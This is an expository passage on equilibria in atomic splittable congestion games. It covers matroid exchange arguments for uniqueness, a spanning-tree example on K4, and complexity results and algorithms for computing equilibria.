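The theorem can fail without differentiability. In an example from Harks and Timmermans, two users each have a demand of 1 and a private link with unit cost 4f. Both can also use a shared link, whose unit cost is f up to a total of 1 and 10f − 9 above it. Suppose the shared link carries exactly 1 unit, of which a user sends t. Moving a little flow off the shared link saves that user 1 + t per unit there, and moving a little onto it adds 1 + 10t per unit. The user's marginal cost on the private link is 8(1 − t), so neither move helps if 8(1 − t) is between 1 + t and 1 + 10t. This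 holds for both users when each has between 7/18 and 11/18 of the shared unit, so every such division is an equilibrium. The paper gives the shares as 1/3 and 2/3, which are just outside this range, but it is correct that there are several equilibria.

### Why several resources must move together

The new lemma does not restrict h to two resources, and for the spanning trees of K₄ it cannot. Harks gives an example with the nodes 1 to 4 and two trees that have no edge in common:

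- the old tree has the edges 14, 23 and 34;
- the new tree has the edges 12, 13 and 24.

Suppose a user has moved 1 unit from the old tree to the new one, and the totals on F = {12, 14, 23} have fallen. The user's load on F has dropped from 2 units to 1. A direction h with only two resources would have to remove 13 or 24 from the new tree and add 14 or 23, and the reverse exchange would have to work in the old tree, but none of the four combinations meets both requirements.

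| Exchange in the new tree | New tree afterwards | Old tree after the reverse exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 13 for 14 | Triangle 1–2–4 | Spanning tree |
| 13 for 23 | Spanning tree | Triangle 1–3–4 |
| 24 for 14 | Spanning tree | Triangle 2–3–4 |
| 24 for 23 | Triangle 1–2–3 | Spanning tree |

Exchanging both edges at once does work. Replacing 13 and 24 with 14 and 23 turns the new tree into 12, 14 and 23, and the reverse exchange turns the old one into 13, 24 and 34. Both results are spanning trees. If both original allocations were equilibria, we would have

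m′₁₃ + m′₂₄ ≤ m′₁₄ + m′₂₃ < m₁₄ + m₂₃ ≤ m₁₃ + m₂₄ < m′₁₃ + m′₂₄.

The earlier theorem did not cover K₄ because, in the same trees, edges 13 and 24 each have a two-way exchange only with edge 34, which cannot replace both.

Single exchanges can still give a contradiction if we alternate between the equilibria. The user could exchange 13 for 23 in the new tree, 23 for 24 in the old one, 24 for 14 in the new one and 14 for 13 in the old one. None of these exchanges lowers its cost, so

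m′₁₃ ≤ m′₂₃ < m₂₃ ≤ m₂₄ < m′₂₄ ≤ m′₁₄ < m₁₄ ≤ m₁₃ < m′₁₃.

The chain returns to its starting point with a higher value. Harks uses cycles of this kind to compute equilibria.

### Where the direction comes from

The lemma relies on a theorem about matroids that Greene published in 1974. If two disjoint bases have r elements each and we choose more than r elements in total from them, then we can swap some of the chosen elements of one basis with some of the chosen elements of the other so that both resulting sets are bases.

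To apply it, Harks first assumes that all loads and limits are whole numbers and represents each unit of load on a resource as a separate copy of that resource. The old and new allocations then become bases of a larger matroid. Once the copies they share are removed, each basis has r elements left. Of these, a in the new basis and a + δ in the old one come from F. The r − a copies outside F in the new basis and the a + δ copies from F in the old basis total r + δ elements, so Greene's theorem applies to these two sets. Counting the exchanged copies of each resource gives h.

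Fractional loads and limits require only a smaller unit. For irrational ones, Harks uses the fact that a direction's feasibility depends only on which limits the user has reached. Nearby rational loads and limits always exist with the same limits reached and the same loads rising and falling, and a direction that works for them also works for the original values.

Greene's theorem, the essential tool for proving uniqueness, was therefore available long before the question was asked. Harks made significant progress only after Oki and Schwarcz (2025) had proved a stronger theorem in *Generalizing the Multiple Exchange Property for Matroid Bases*. They show that, for any selection of elements from each of two bases, some exchange includes both selections and is no larger than the largest independent set within the two selections combined. (An independent set is any subset of a basis.) Harks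 selects the elements that should stay in place and exchanges all the others. This exchanges at least δ elements, whereas Greene's theorem guarantees only one. The algorithm for finding the equilibrium needs the larger exchange, although the uniqueness proof does not.

### Finding an equilibrium can be hard

Proving that an equilibrium exists or is unique may not give an efficient way to find it. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode (2018) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each user has its own straight-line unit cost on every link. This holds even with two users on a network that can be drawn without crossing links.

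PPAD is the class of search problems that can be solved by following a path from a known end to another end, which must exist. It is easy to compute the next and previous state from any given one, but there may be exponentially many states, and following the path can take exponentially many steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is also PPAD-complete, and Klimm and Warode prove hardness by turning such games into routing games.

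Their path starts with all demands at zero and raises them in proportion. The equilibrium moves along a straight line until a user starts or stops using a link, and then continues along another line. With user-specific costs, the demands may have to fall before they can rise again. If the path crosses a demand level going up, then down, then up again, there are at least three equilibria at that level. Klimm and Warode show that the number of equilibria is odd except for a negligible set of costs and demands, which fits the rule that the indices of all equilibria add up to 1. They also give an example from this set with infinitely many equilibria.

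If all users face the same affine costs, the demands never have to decrease along the path. In this case, a single equilibrium is easy to find anyway, because it minimises the convex potential.

When there are several equilibria, choosing among them can also be hard. *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* proves that, in general networks with common convex costs, it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium keeps every user's cost at or below a given number. The proof builds on the 2009 counterexample and encodes the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target.

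Uniqueness removes the need to choose among equilibria but does not by itself give a fast way to compute one. The same paper gives two algorithms for parallel links, where the equilibrium is always unique. The first searches for the users' multipliers. Once these are known, summing the equilibrium condition over the users of a link gives the link's total flow, and the total gives each user's flow. In the running example with multipliers of 6 and 8, both users use the first link, so 2(1 + f) + f = 14 and f = 4. The unit cost is then 5, so the users' flows are 6 − 5 = 1 and 8 − 5 = 3. If the multipliers are wrong, the resulting flows do not add up to the users' demands.

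Raising one user's multiplier raises the demand these flows would meet for that user but not for anyone else. Each multiplier can therefore be found by binary search, but the search for one user's multiplier contains a search for the next user's, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of users. The second algorithm groups users who use the same links, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of links instead.

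### A polynomial-time algorithm for polymatroids

With user-specific straight-line costs, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on what users may choose. The problem is PPAD-complete on networks, but Harks gives a polynomial-time algorithm for polymatroids. It finds the exact equilibrium if all slopes are positive, the cost coefficients are rational and the limits are whole numbers. Harks and Timmermans had already found such an algorithm for parallel links.

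The algorithm requires users to allocate their demand in packets of a fixed size. It starts with packets too large for anybody to use, so the only equilibrium has no demand allocated, and then halves the packet size repeatedly. After each halving, it keeps most of the previous allocation fixed and finds an equilibrium for the small remainder.

This works because equilibria at successive packet sizes are close together. With n users, m resources and unchanged limits, the total on any resource differs by at most n·m²·(k + h) between an equilibrium with packets of size k and one with packets of size h. The bound does not depend on the costs. If the loads differed by much more than the packet sizes, a cycle of exchanges like the one in K₄ would again lead to a contradiction. The algorithm needs the larger exchanges from Oki and Schwarcz for this step.

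The limits must also be multiples of the packet size, but rounding them up can break submodularity. For example, if there are four resources, each set's limit is the number of resources in it, and packets have size 2, rounding up gives {1, 2} and {2, 3} a limit of 2 each, their union a limit of 4 and their intersection a limit of 2. These limits violate submodularity, which would require 2 + 2 ≥ 4 + 2. Harks fixes this by adding k·|S|·(2m − |S|) to the rounded limit of each set S, where |S| is the number of resources in S, and then capping the result at the demand rounded down to whole packets. The correction disappears once the packet size reaches 1.

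A packet game can have several equilibria, as games with unsplittable traffic can, but they all approach the original game's unique equilibrium as the packets shrink. The loads in that equilibrium are fractions, and Harks proves a bound on their denominators. After the packet size has been halved enough times, only one fraction that meets this bound is close enough to each computed load, so the algorithm can recover the exact equilibrium.

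The proven bound on the running time is polynomial but very large. The bound on the number of submodular minimisations per halving grows like n⁶m²³, and each minimisation is a standard but substantial computation. The algorithm also requires straight-line costs, whereas the uniqueness theorem allows any costs that are strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable. With curved costs the equilibrium loads can be irrational, in which case the last step could not recover them as fractions.
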